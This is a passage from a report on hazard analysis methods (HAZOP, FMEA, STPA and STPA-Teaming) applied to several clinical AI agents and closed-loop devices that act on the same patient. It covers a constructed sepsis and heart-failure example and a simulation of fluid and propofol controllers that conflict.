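HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team states what a flow is supposed to do, then goes through a list of guide words, each suggesting a way the flow could deviate. For every deviation that seems possible, the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

The flow can be the message that Agent A sends to Agent B. Suppose the intention is that Agent B receives one label, for the right patient, based on all the X-ray images, within two minutes. The guide words then produce deviations such as these:

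| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The label never arrives. | Agent B reads the blank as "no fracture" and puts the patient last. |
| More | Two labels arrive, because staff repeated the X-ray. | Agent B keeps using the older one. |
| Less | The label arrives without Agent A's warning that the image was blurred. | Agent B treats a doubtful label as firm. |
| Other than | The label is wrong or belongs to another patient. | Agent B gives the patient the wrong priority. |
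| Early | The label arrives before staff have taken the second view. | Agent B fixes the priority on half the evidence. |
| Late | The correct label arrives an hour later. | Agent B has already decided and does not decide again. |

An FMEA of either product could easily miss the last row. Agent A's maker may promise a result within an hour, while Agent B's maker assumes that every label arrives within two minutes. Each product meets its own specification, and the hazard comes from the mismatch between the two time limits. A HAZOP team can find it because they examine the message itself, which each maker might regard as the other's responsibility.

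The result still depends on which flows the team draws. For example, two prediction models might each send a nurse ten alerts a shift when the nurse has time for only fifteen in total. If the team examines each model's alerts separately, it finds no deviation, because each model sends the intended ten. If it draws a single flow of all alerts reaching the nurse, the guide word "more" leads the team to ask what happens when twenty arrive.

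Some interactions have no flow to examine. In the potassium case, no message passes between the program that stops the drug and the one that renews it, so a team that examines only existing messages will miss the problem. A good chairperson might ask whether a message ought to exist, but the guide words alone do not prompt that question.

Methods that examine one part at a time also have difficulty with feedback. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) points out that HAZOP does not explicitly model feedback loops or how far clinicians trust a system's output. In a feedback loop, agents B and C could strengthen each other's mistaken view of a patient even if each message accurately reports the sender's decision.

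Hazards can also come from combinations of deviations. The fracture diagram might have five flows: A to B, A to C, B to C, C to B, and C to the nurse. Applying six guide words to each flow gives 30 deviations, which a team could discuss in a day or two. Pairing deviations on different flows adds another 360 cases, and few teams would have the patience to discuss those. The misread fracture is dangerous because of one such pair, a wrong label to Agent B and a wrong instruction to the nurse, which have the same cause. A team has a fair chance of noticing this if it traces each deviation back to its source, but not if it fills in the table row by row.

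### HAZOP in medicine

Analysts have adapted the guide words for software. The NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* describes a variant for systems that pass information: "incorrect", "early", "late", "commission" (something happens that should not) and "omission" (something fails to happen).

*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) uses SHARD, a method based on HAZOP, to analyse the care pathway for patients who take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, before chest surgery. Mistakes with these drugs can leave a patient with a dangerously irregular heartbeat after the operation. The researchers first used expert opinion to predict how medication errors might arise, then checked those predictions by applying machine learning to hospital records to find which factors actually occurred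 together and in what order events happened.

This combination could help find interaction hazards, because the records might reveal a link between two programs that nobody had drawn. But it requires records of the programs working together, so it cannot help a hospital decide whether to connect them.

Jia and colleagues also mention SAM, a project on the safety of intravenous medication that uses technology to automate cross-checks and considers whether patients and clinicians would accept it. An automated cross-check is a second system acting on the same dose, and methods that examine one part at a time are weakest at analysing how two such systems interact. If the check and the infusion pump both take the dose from one entry in the record, neither will catch a mistake in that entry. Applying the guide word "other than" to the entry would reveal the shared source.

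The closest work on AI products deals with one system at a time. One example is *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, by Jia, Lawton and colleagues. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) choose guide words for systems that perceive their surroundings through machine learning, and illustrate them with a partial analysis of a road vehicle. Agent A also interprets images, so a hospital could borrow the approach but would have to work out the medical deviations itself.

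Several of these researchers share the view, set out by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues in *The Safety of Autonomy*, that autonomy does not overturn existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them where machine learning is used for perception or decisions. The message table gives this view limited support, because an old method found new hazards when the only change was to apply it to a flow of messages.

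### Would another team find the same hazards?

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited teams at two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful monitoring. Both teams divided the process into the same main steps, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the teams' scores led to different priorities.

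The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures neither team found. One team found 17 of the other's 50 failures, or 34%. If a team finds that share of all failures, the process has about 147 (50 ÷ 0.34), and the two teams together found 83 of them. The real total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the more obvious failures.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 relevant incidents. Of the nine they had not foreseen, seven were doses that staff failed to give. Missed doses were the most commonly reported failure, and a HAZOP team would probably have thought of them, because "no" is the first guide word. The comparison is small and hospital staff report only some incidents, so the 59% success rate is not precise, but underreporting cannot explain why two teams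 of professionals left out missed doses.

These results are more worrying for interactions than for single products. The teams worked for the same trust, on the same drugs, and still disagreed about most of the failures. Two AI makers have less in common, so a hospital cannot expect their separate files to be compatible. It also cannot use scores to rank one maker's failures against another's. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, a report on training in radiotherapy, warns against comparing scores even between groups at the same seminar.

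Running a joint analysis for every pair of products would be impractical. In published health-care studies, an FMEA took on average eight 90-minute meetings with eight people, or 96 hours of staff time. Forty products form 780 pairs, so analyzing them all at that rate would take almost 75,000 hours.

### Language models as assistants

Language models might reduce this effort and suggest failures that a team would miss. Nair and colleagues tested the idea on the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program that outlines tumours and organs on a scan and plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed the program and, in one study, listed 290 possible failures. Team members then asked four language models for more, and the models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were meaningless or irrelevant, which left 79 new failures.

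Three of the 79 risks scored above 125, and all three concerned gaps between people and software. In the worst (360), staff skip a quality check because they assume that the program or a colleague has already done it. In another, everyone silently leaves the responsibility to someone else, and in the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines. An FMEA worksheet can therefore include hazards that arise between parts, if somebody thinks of them. Users at two South African centres found the three risks plausible but said their own procedures already guarded against them.

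The study does not show that the models were better than giving experts more time, because no second group of experts spent the same time searching without them. The models were also poor at scoring risk. They gave the new failures an average risk priority number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated the harm as more severe and harder to detect. A hospital that relied on the models' scores would treat far too many problems as urgent.

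Ratings were also the weak point in a larger test from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading language models hazard analyses based on 3,000 industrial cases. The models often described hazards plausibly but assigned the official risk class poorly. The best scored 0.261 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The models frequently left out critical circumstances, and they misjudged whether a driver could still avert the accident. In a hospital, the corresponding mistakes would be to omit the presence of a second agent and to misjudge whether a nurse could step in.

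A test of five older language models suggests that software can also miss hazards that appear only when readings are considered together. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave the models readings from several safety sensors. They almost always noticed when one reading passed its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high together and each was just inside its limit. Newer models may well do better, and the test was neither an FMEA nor a HAZOP. A hospital that wants a model's help finding interaction hazards should test it on cases where every product looks normal by itself.

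Another approach is to share what teams have already found. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a toolkit that combines a database of failures from many FMEAs with a language-model assistant. Radiotherapy staff in several countries rated it usable, though its developers want stronger safeguards against invented answers. Such a database could help when two teams find different failures, but it will help with interactions only if people enter failures that involve more than one product.

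### The case for the meeting

Defenders of FMEA reply that the discussion is useful even if the scores are not. Even Shebl and colleagues accept that it helps people from different professions map and understand a process. One of them shadowed hospital pharmacists for two weeks and found the same main steps that the teams had drawn. The flowchart was therefore the most dependable product of the exercise, and an analysis of interactions has to start with one.

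This is a good argument for holding the meeting, but a weak one for multiplying the scores, which takes up much of the time. It also makes who attends more important than the worksheet. DeRosier and colleagues recommend including someone who knows the process well and someone who does not know it at all. When two AI products are involved, the hospital would also need a person from each maker. In the potassium case, a doctor could then ask who reads the instruction to stop the drug, and the renewal company's engineer might answer that their program never receives it.

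## How does STPA find harm when every system works as designed?

In the potassium case, a meeting would uncover the hazard only if a doctor thought to ask who reads the instruction to stop the drug. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) makes that question routine. For each command in a system, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous and checks whether the person or program giving it has the information to recognize the danger.

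### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STPA in the late 2000s. Its main attraction is that it covers accidents in which nothing breaks, as well as those in which a part does. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives a fairly harmless example from the coast of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When drivers parked on the ferries and switched off their engines, the motion of the ferries triggered the devices. Every device worked as designed, but the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars.

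Leveson and Thomas explain that examining parts separately gives the right answer only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, and if the parts do not affect one another through feedback or other indirect routes. Two AI products that treat the same patient can break both conditions, so testing each product alone can miss harm that they cause together.

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller is a person or program that makes decisions to reach a goal. It sends commands, called control actions, to whatever it controls and receives feedback in return. Its process model is its internal picture of what it controls, and its control algorithm is the set of rules that turns this picture into a command. In an automated insulin pump, for example, the process model might hold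 estimates of the wearer's glucose and of the insulin still active in the body, and the control algorithm uses both to set the next dose.

A controller can follow its rules perfectly and still cause an accident if its process model is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down its engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs shook the sensors and produced the same signal, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was 40 metres up. Engineers had expected the false signal, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements.

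A hospital adds another way for a process model to go wrong, because a second controller may have changed the patient.

### Two agents and one patient

This example is constructed, with simplified medicine and invented numbers. A 74-year-old woman with heart failure comes into hospital with pneumonia. Two agents are allowed to place orders for her without a doctor's approval.

The sepsis agent orders half a litre of intravenous fluid when infection is likely and blood pressure is low. Sepsis widens the blood vessels and makes them leak, so too little fluid stays in circulation. The heart-failure agent orders a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water, when weight rises and the oxygen level falls. These are signs that a weak heart is letting fluid collect in the lungs. Each agent follows its own guideline without error.

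STPA begins with the losses that nobody is willing to accept, and then with the hazards that could lead to them:

- Loss 1: The patient dies.
- Loss 2: The patient suffers lasting organ damage.
- Hazard 1 (H1): The patient has too little fluid in circulation to supply her organs.
- Hazard 2 (H2): The patient has so much fluid in her lungs that she cannot take in enough oxygen.
- Hazard 3 (H3): The patient's blood potassium is outside the safe range.

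All three hazards can lead to either loss. None of them mentions an agent, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe the state of the whole system and leave causes for later. An analyst who wrote "the heart-failure agent gives a wrong order" would already have assumed that this agent was the cause.

The third hazard, a fall in potassium, is easy to overlook. Diuretics remove potassium from the body, and ordinary intravenous salt solution does not replace it. A patient who receives both can therefore lose potassium while her fluid volume stays normal, and a chart of fluid in and fluid out would not show the loss.

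Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the patient must have enough fluid in circulation to supply her organs." Neither agent's maker could guarantee this alone, because the other agent also changes how much fluid is in circulation.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The on-call doctor is at the top and can pause either agent. The two agents are side by side below the doctor, and both send orders to the nurse, who sets up the infusions. The patient is at the bottom. Blood pressure and laboratory results go to the sepsis agent, while weight and oxygen level go to the heart-failure agent. The doctor gets a summary from each agent every twelve hours.

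Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands and have no way to detect the conflict. The diagram here shows that flaw, since both agents' commands end at the same patient and no line joins the agents. A HAZOP team would have had no message between the agents to examine. The nurse receives both orders, but as separate tasks that may fall in different shifts.

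### Four ways for an order to be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe because the controller withholds it, gives it at all, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. The following table applies these categories to the two orders.

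| How the order is unsafe | Sepsis agent: fluid | Heart-failure agent: diuretic |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No fluid when sepsis has left too little in circulation (H1) | No diuretic when fluid is filling the lungs (H2) |
| Given | Fluid when the lungs are already overloaded (H2) | Diuretic when there is too little fluid in circulation (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | Fluid two hours after blood pressure has fallen (H1) | Diuretic before the patient has recovered from shock (H1) |
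| Wrong duration | Fluid that runs on after blood pressure has recovered (H2) | Diuretic infusion that runs on after the excess fluid has gone (H1, H3) |

Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts and could easily leave one out.

A nurse might well notice some of these mistakes, but their rows stay in the table. The handbook describes STPA as a worst-case method, so an existing safeguard is no reason to delete an unsafe command. Keeping these rows makes the lists long, but it guards against the mistake in the fracture example, where the team counted on a nurse whom Agent C had moved.

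The first two rows show that giving this patient more fluid and withholding it can both be unsafe at the same time. Leaky vessels let fluid out of the blood without removing it from the body, so she can have too little fluid in circulation while having too much in her lungs. A rule that simply forbids one of the orders would replace one hazard with another.

### From unsafe orders to scenarios and requirements

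In the fourth step, analysts work out how the unsafe commands could come about. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts the explanations into four classes. In the first two, the controller gives an unsafe command, either despite correct feedback or because its feedback is wrong or missing. In the other two, the command is sound but goes wrong on its way to the process or in the process itself.

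The first scenario for the two agents comes from missing information. At 2 a.m. the patient's blood pressure falls, and over the next four hours the sepsis agent orders three half-litres of fluid. These add 1.5 kilograms to her weight, and some of the fluid reaches her lungs. At 6 a.m. the heart-failure agent receives the higher weight and the lower oxygen level. The only explanation in its process model is worsening heart failure, so it orders a diuretic infusion. By 8 a.m. she has passed more than a litre of urine and her blood pressure has fallen again. The only explanation in the sepsis agent's model is a worsening infection, so it orders more fluid.

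Each round reduces blood flow to her kidneys and lowers her potassium. Every measurement is accurate, so checking the sensors would not help. Neither agent receives information about what caused the change.

In the second scenario, somebody notices the problem, and at 9 a.m. the doctor tells the heart-failure agent to stop giving diuretics. The agent places no new orders, but the infusion from 6 a.m. keeps running because the instruction went only to the agent and not to the pump. The doctor's screen shows that diuretics have stopped while the patient's blood pressure keeps falling. Leveson and Thomas warn that a line in a control structure shows only that a controller can send a command, not that the command will be carried out.

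These scenarios lead to four safety requirements:

1. Before ordering fluid or a diuretic, each agent must receive every such order from any source in the past 24 hours, with the amount the patient actually got.
2. The heart-failure agent must separate weight gained from infusions from other weight gain.
3. When a patient has both low blood pressure and fluid in the lungs, the agents must pass the decision to a doctor, and call a second doctor if the first has not answered in ten minutes.
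4. A command to stop a drug must also stop any infusion already running, and the pump must confirm that it has stopped.

The third requirement has a time limit because, as the dilemma in the table shows, an agent that just waits is withholding treatment. A doctor also has options that neither agent has, such as a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

### Why one command at a time is not enough

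This analysis revealed the conflict partly because the example was built around it. An analyst reviewing forty products, with no warning of the conflict, could fill in the same kind of table and miss it.

Each cell in the table concerns a single command. Giving fluid to a patient with low blood pressure counts as safe in the table, as does giving a diuretic to a patient whose lungs are filling with fluid. The danger arises when one patient gets both within a few hours, and the table has no cell for that. Standard STPA allows the analyst to include "while the other agent's fluid is running" in the context, but it doesn't prompt the analyst to check each combination.

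Carmakers met this problem before hospitals did. Placke (2014), in *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, developed a way to analyse several control systems together, including systems that different teams had designed without coordination, and named health care as one of the fields that needed it. Analysts take the unsafe commands that an ordinary STPA has already found and look for conflicts between controllers. Placke, Thomas and Suo (2015), in *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*, applied the method to three driver aids: one that holds the brakes when the car stops, one that switches off the idling engine, and adaptive cruise control. Their first analysis found conflicts that would have kept the three aids from working together on the road.

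A hospital could try the same idea on the table above. For each order an agent is supposed to give, the analyst asks whether it would create a context in which the other agent's order becomes unsafe. A diuretic lowers the volume of circulating blood, which can create the context in the sepsis agent's first cell. Fluid can fill the lungs, which is the context in the heart-failure agent's first cell. Two makers who had each done an ordinary STPA could make this comparison in an afternoon if they were willing to exchange tables.

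### Gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Andrew Kopeikin's doctoral thesis at MIT, supervised by Leveson, presents a fuller method called STPA-Teaming. It makes three additions to STPA. The control structure shows how controllers work together. In the third step, analysts look for unsafe combinations of commands as well as single unsafe commands. In the fourth, they look for causes in how the controllers coordinate.

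The search for combinations considers four problems with authority: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. Each has a counterpart in the sepsis example.

Cautious design could leave a gap in care. Suppose the sepsis agent's maker excludes patients with heart failure, because fluid is risky for them, and the heart-failure agent's maker excludes patients with low blood pressure, because diuretics are risky for them. Each exclusion is sensible, but together they leave this patient, who has both conditions, with no agent, while the ward staff assume that two are managing her care.

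Both agents control the amount of fluid in the patient's body, one by adding it and the other by removing it, so their authority overlaps. The overlap would grow if the hospital let both order fluid. Each could then respond to the same fall in blood pressure by ordering half a litre, and the patient would get a litre.

When the patient moves from the emergency department to the cardiac ward, the heart-failure agent takes over. If the sepsis agent's last infusion is still running, her condition will be changing for reasons missing from the new agent's process model.

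The heart-failure agent is also responsible for keeping fluid out of her lungs but has no authority to stop the drip that is putting fluid there. It can only order a diuretic. Letting it request a pause in the infusion might help more than making its predictions more accurate.

To look for causes, the method uses nine patterns of collaboration set out a year earlier in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023). One is cognitive alignment, meaning whether the controllers' process models agree. They disagree in the first scenario, where one agent's model shows the patient with too little fluid and the other's shows her with too much. Another is dynamic membership, where controllers join or leave the group, as would happen if the patient's own agent renewed her diuretic tablets from home.

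Kopeikin and colleagues also classify groups of controllers by whether they were designed together or "meet in field", and by whether their aims are cooperative, adversarial or mixed. Hospital agents from different makers are a harder case because they meet in the field and their aims are often not fully cooperative.

### How fast the combinations grow

In the example, each agent has one order to give or withhold, which makes four combinations. If both agents may order both treatments, each agent has four possibilities (neither, fluid only, diuretic only, or both), and two agents make 4 × 4 = 16. Kopeikin and colleagues list the same 16 for two controllers with two actions each. Every further agent multiplies the number by four:

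| Agents | Combinations of orders | Cases if the analyst ignores who gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4 |

Reviewing the combinations for ten agents at one minute each would take nearly nine years of full-time work. These figures leave out timing. For two controllers with one action each, Kopeikin and colleagues add eight cases, based on which controller's action starts or ends first.

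Kopeikin handles this growth with an algorithm that uses abstraction, leaving out detail until it matters, and automates part of the search. In the sepsis example, the analyst first leaves out who gives each order and asks only whether anyone gives the patient fluid and whether anyone gives her a diuretic. This produces four cases, however many agents there are.

For a patient with low blood pressure and clear lungs, the "neither" case is dangerous, and so are both cases that include a diuretic. With ten agents, those two diuretic cases represent more than a million combinations, but one requirement covers them all: while blood pressure is low, no agent may order a diuretic without a doctor.

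The remaining case, fluid without a diuretic, may still be unsafe, because "fluid from anyone" includes three agents ordering half a litre each. The analyst has to restore some detail by asking whether nobody, one agent or several agents ordered each treatment. Two treatments then give 3 × 3 = 9 cases, whether there are three agents or ten. Abstraction saves a great deal of work, but an analyst who stops at the first level will miss overlapping orders.

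Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a design in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same design had missed. This is encouraging, but Kopeikin invented the method, and a second analysis of any system will probably find something new. Later work has also been in aviation. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applied STPA-Teaming to laser links between aircraft. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to drone swarms. There appears to be no published clinical use of STPA-Teaming, so its application to the two agents here is only an illustration.

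### STPA in health care

Ordinary STPA has a longer history of clinical use. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) applied it to surgical robots, and radiotherapy departments have used it several times since.

The most detailed recent case is a radiotherapy machine that takes an X-ray image every few seconds during treatment and adjusts the beam to follow a tumour as the patient breathes. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) examines its use at a large public hospital that had just installed two. Four medical physicists experienced in hazard analysis did most of the work, and a hospital team of two physicists and two radiation therapists corrected it.

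The control structure ran from the oncologist to the patient and had 12 subsystems and 21 control actions. The analysis yielded 108 unsafe control actions and 595 scenarios. The hospital team then rated how interesting each scenario was, giving priority to those that were new, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks. The team pursued 61 scenarios and put 440 in the lowest group, mostly because current practice already dealt with those.

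In one unsafe control action, the therapist loads a treatment plan without entering the tracking settings. The top-rated scenarios for how this could happen involved no fault in the machine. A therapist might believe that the default settings suited everyone, or not know that the settings should differ between patients. The hospital decided to test how sensitive the tracking was to its settings and to write guidance for the staff at the console. Thirty-four of the 61 scenarios concerned commands not directly connected with the tracking system, so an analysis of that system alone would probably have missed many of them.

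The researchers treated the manufacturer's software as a black box because the hospital could change its settings but not how it worked. A hospital with two agents would have to do the same, which would make the fourth step difficult. For example, the first sepsis scenario depends on what the heart-failure agent infers from a rise in weight. To write that scenario, the hospital would have to ask the agent's manufacturer or try the agent on test cases.

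Hagiwara and colleagues used STPA on a smaller system, a program that helps a clinician make a diagnosis and explains its answer. They identified 5 control actions, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, from which they derived six design guidelines. One guideline is that the program should show when different methods of explaining its answer disagree. They tried this on 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13, where 1 is complete agreement.

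The researchers present disagreement between the two methods as a useful warning that an explanation is unreliable. But they count anything up to 0.4 as low agreement, so the warning would go off for almost every image, and clinicians would soon ignore it. Their example of a suspicious case had an agreement score of 0.363, well above the average. They have not yet tested the design with clinicians. STPA can produce a reasonable requirement, in this case to warn about doubtful explanations, but any particular way of meeting it still needs testing.

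Neither study looked at AI products from different makers acting on the same patient.

### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, including a close relative of FMEA, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, the analysts studied a system without being told that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause.

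Tests of that last kind are the most persuasive, because the right answer is known and a longer list doesn't improve the result. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and the evidence they cite is presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops, where people who found that the method added nothing seldom present.

Figures from health care give a hospital reason to doubt the claim that STPA saves time. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for an analysis like theirs, whereas published FMEAs in health care took an average of 96 hours. This doesn't show that STPA is slower on the same task, because the systems were different and a whole radiotherapy pathway is a large subject.

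The misread fracture, where the FMEA worksheet had nothing to list for Agents B and C, shows more clearly what STPA adds. Leveson and Thomas require the context of an unsafe control action to state what is actually true, not what the controller's process model contains. An STPA table would therefore include "Agent B gives low priority to a patient with a complex fracture". The analyst would then identify the wrong label at the fourth step, as one possible cause of that action. An FMEA team can also identify the action as a failure by defining Agent B's purpose broadly, but STPA requires the analyst to include it.

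STPA also needs different information from FMEA. Hindmarsh and colleagues point out that an FMEA team has to know every step of a process, while an STPA team mainly has to know who commands whom and what information comes back. A hospital can usually find that out even when a product's internal steps are secret.

### Three objections

The most practical objection to STPA is the labour it requires. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, about a robot that helps people put on clothes, warns that STPA involves assessing more variables than traditional methods. In the radiotherapy study, the hospital had no further interest in three-quarters of the scenarios.

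Some of that work is avoidable. Hindmarsh and colleagues recommend limiting the losses to outcomes that are truly unacceptable. They had included mental distress to patients or staff as a hazard, which brought in many minor scenarios. They also found that when the model changed, they had to revise only the parts connected to the change. A hospital that installs a new agent could add it to an existing control structure instead of starting again. Language models may also reduce the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool for filling in an analysis and tracking its links.

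Organizing the analysis around what the products control would reduce the work of studying interactions the most. If four of a hospital's forty products affect a patient's fluid balance, one control structure can include all four, replacing six pairwise analyses.

A second objection is that the result depends on who does the analysis. Hagiwara and colleagues list "clinician relies too heavily" on the program as a hazard, but under the handbook's rules it is a cause, because it describes one part of the system rather than a state of the whole system. Another team might have started with "patient receives treatment for a disease she does not have" and produced a different analysis. The radiotherapy team's ratings depended on the hospital's recent experience, and the researchers say their priorities cannot be applied to other departments.

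Users have complained in particular about the fourth step, which one user quoted in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) said "feels ad-hoc". Thomas proposed the four classes of scenario in response. He reports that they make results more consistent and have always turned up cases that earlier analyses overlooked, though they take longer to teach. A more convincing test would give the same system to two separate teams and compare their lists, as Shebl and colleagues did with FMEA. Until someone does that, there is little reason to assume that two STPA teams would agree much better than the two FMEA teams did.

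The third objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. Hindmarsh and colleagues accept this limit and describe STPA as a hazard analysis, not a risk assessment. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on the risk matrix used by the US Department of Defense, argues that quantitative methods leave out any hazard that nobody can quantify. The argument is a good one for interactions between new products, because the conditional probabilities are missing anyway and an FMEA score would only hide that.

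STPA does not tell a hospital which of 595 scenarios to deal with first. The hospital can partly rank them by severity, since every unsafe control action traces back to a loss and the hospital can rank its losses, but it has to estimate frequency separately. To estimate how often fluid and diuretic orders would conflict, it could count past patients who met both agents' rules on the same day. That would give the number of patients exposed, but not how far their blood pressure would swing once both agents were responding to it. Estimating the swing requires running the two agents together on a model of the patient.

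## Can two closed-loop devices harm the patient they share?

The sepsis and heart-failure agents were a constructed example, but researchers have simulated two closed-loop devices with a similar conflict. One gives fluid to raise blood pressure after bleeding, while the other gives the sedative propofol to hold a chosen depth of sedation. Doctors often avoid the conflict by giving the treatments in turn. *De-conflicting management of fluid resuscitation and intravenous medication infusion* (2024), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Maryland, explains that wounded soldiers usually get fluid first and drugs afterwards, but some need both at once.

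### How fluid and propofol work against each other

The fluid device measures blood pressure and adjusts an infusion. The sedation device measures the Bispectral Index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the patient's electrical brain activity. A lower score means deeper sedation. Neither device receives information from the other.

Suppose a sedated patient has lost blood:

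1. Blood pressure is below its set point, so the fluid device gives fluid.
2. The fluid dilutes the propofol in the blood, sedation becomes lighter and BIS rises.
3. The sedation device gives more propofol.
4. Propofol widens the arteries and veins, which lowers blood pressure.
5. The fluid device gives more fluid, and the cycle starts again.

Yin, Tivay and colleagues (2022), in *Conflicting interactions in multiple closed-loop controlled critical care Treatments*, warn that the devices could go on giving more of both indefinitely. Whether that happens depends on how much extra fluid each round calls for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient first needs 500 ml, and that each dose of fluid leads, by way of the extra propofol, to another dose 40% as large. The doses are then 500, 200, 80 and 32 ml, and so on:

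total fluid = first dose ÷ (1 − r) = 500 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 833 ml

Here r is the ratio of each dose to the one before. If r is 0.9, the total is 5 litres. If r is 1 or more, the doses never shrink and the total has no limit. Patients differ in how strongly they react to fluid and to propofol, so the same two devices could suit one patient and overload another.

### The model patient

To find out how large these effects might be, the researchers built a mathematical model of a patient. They work at the University of Maryland, the University of Texas Medical Branch and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the article states that it does not represent the FDA's views. The model contains a relation that matters for everything that follows:

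blood pressure ≈ cardiac output × vascular resistance

Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps in a minute. Vascular resistance is how strongly the blood vessels oppose the flow. Propofol lowers vascular resistance and lets the veins hold more blood, so less returns to the heart. Fluid raises cardiac output.

The model also calculates the concentration of propofol in the blood by dividing the amount there by a volume that grows as the patient receives fluid. If fluid expands that volume by 20%, the concentration falls by about 17% (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83) until the device gives more propofol or the drug flows back from the tissues.

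The data on bleeding and fluid came from 28 sheep that had each lost 25 ml of blood per kilogram of body weight and then received fluid from a closed-loop device. The data on propofol's effect on the circulation came from 17 adults who had received it at three doses. To combine the two species, the researchers assumed that a given dose changes the circulation by the same percentage in a sheep as in a person. The fitted model's typical error was below 12% for the sheep measurements and below 5% for the human ones.

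Yin and colleagues then compared the model with published experiments that they had not used for fitting, four on bleeding or fluid and one on propofol. The model reproduced the direction of the changes and, in most cases, roughly their size. But they tested the fluid and propofol parts separately, and none of the comparisons measured BIS while a subject was receiving fluid. They rely on earlier experiments in rats and pigs for the dilution effect, which found that propofol acts more strongly after blood loss. The interaction is therefore the least tested part of the model, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their exact size.

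### Targets that the devices cannot both reach

A clinician gives each device a set point, for example a blood pressure of 85 mmHg and a BIS of 60. Some pairs of set points are impossible to reach with safe doses. The researchers call the remaining pairs the reachable region. They found it by calculating where blood pressure and BIS would settle for many combinations of fluid and propofol.

In their main example, the patient has lost 0.75 litres of blood. The fluid device may give 1.5 litres in total, and the sedation device may give propofol up to a rate that would bring BIS down to 30 before any fluid. (The article prints this rate as 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is about 1 milligram an hour for a 70-kilogram adult. That is far too little to sedate anyone, so the unit should probably be milligrams.)

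The simulated devices behaved as follows:

| Set points | With dose limits | Without dose limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the reachable region | Both devices reach their targets. | The limits make no difference to the final result. |
| Blood pressure target too high | BIS reaches its target, but blood pressure stays too low. | Both reach their targets, with massive doses and dangerous cardiac output and resistance. |
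| Sedation target too deep | Blood pressure reaches its target, but BIS stays too high. | Both reach their targets, with the same dangers. |

The dose limits make the conflict visible. A nurse who sees a pump at its maximum while blood pressure is still low will call a doctor. Without limits, the screen shows that both devices have reached their targets, so the nurse has no reason to call. In the invented example above, a limit of 1.5 litres would stop the fluid device in any patient whose r is above two-thirds, because 500 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 1,500 ml.

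The reachable region also depends on the type of fluid. Colloids contain large molecules that tend to stay in the bloodstream, while much of an ordinary salt solution, or crystalloid, leaks into the tissues. In the model, a crystalloid had almost no lasting effect on blood pressure but still diluted the propofol, so the reachable region was much smaller. A hospital that switched fluids could make a familiar pair of set points unreachable without changing anything on either device.

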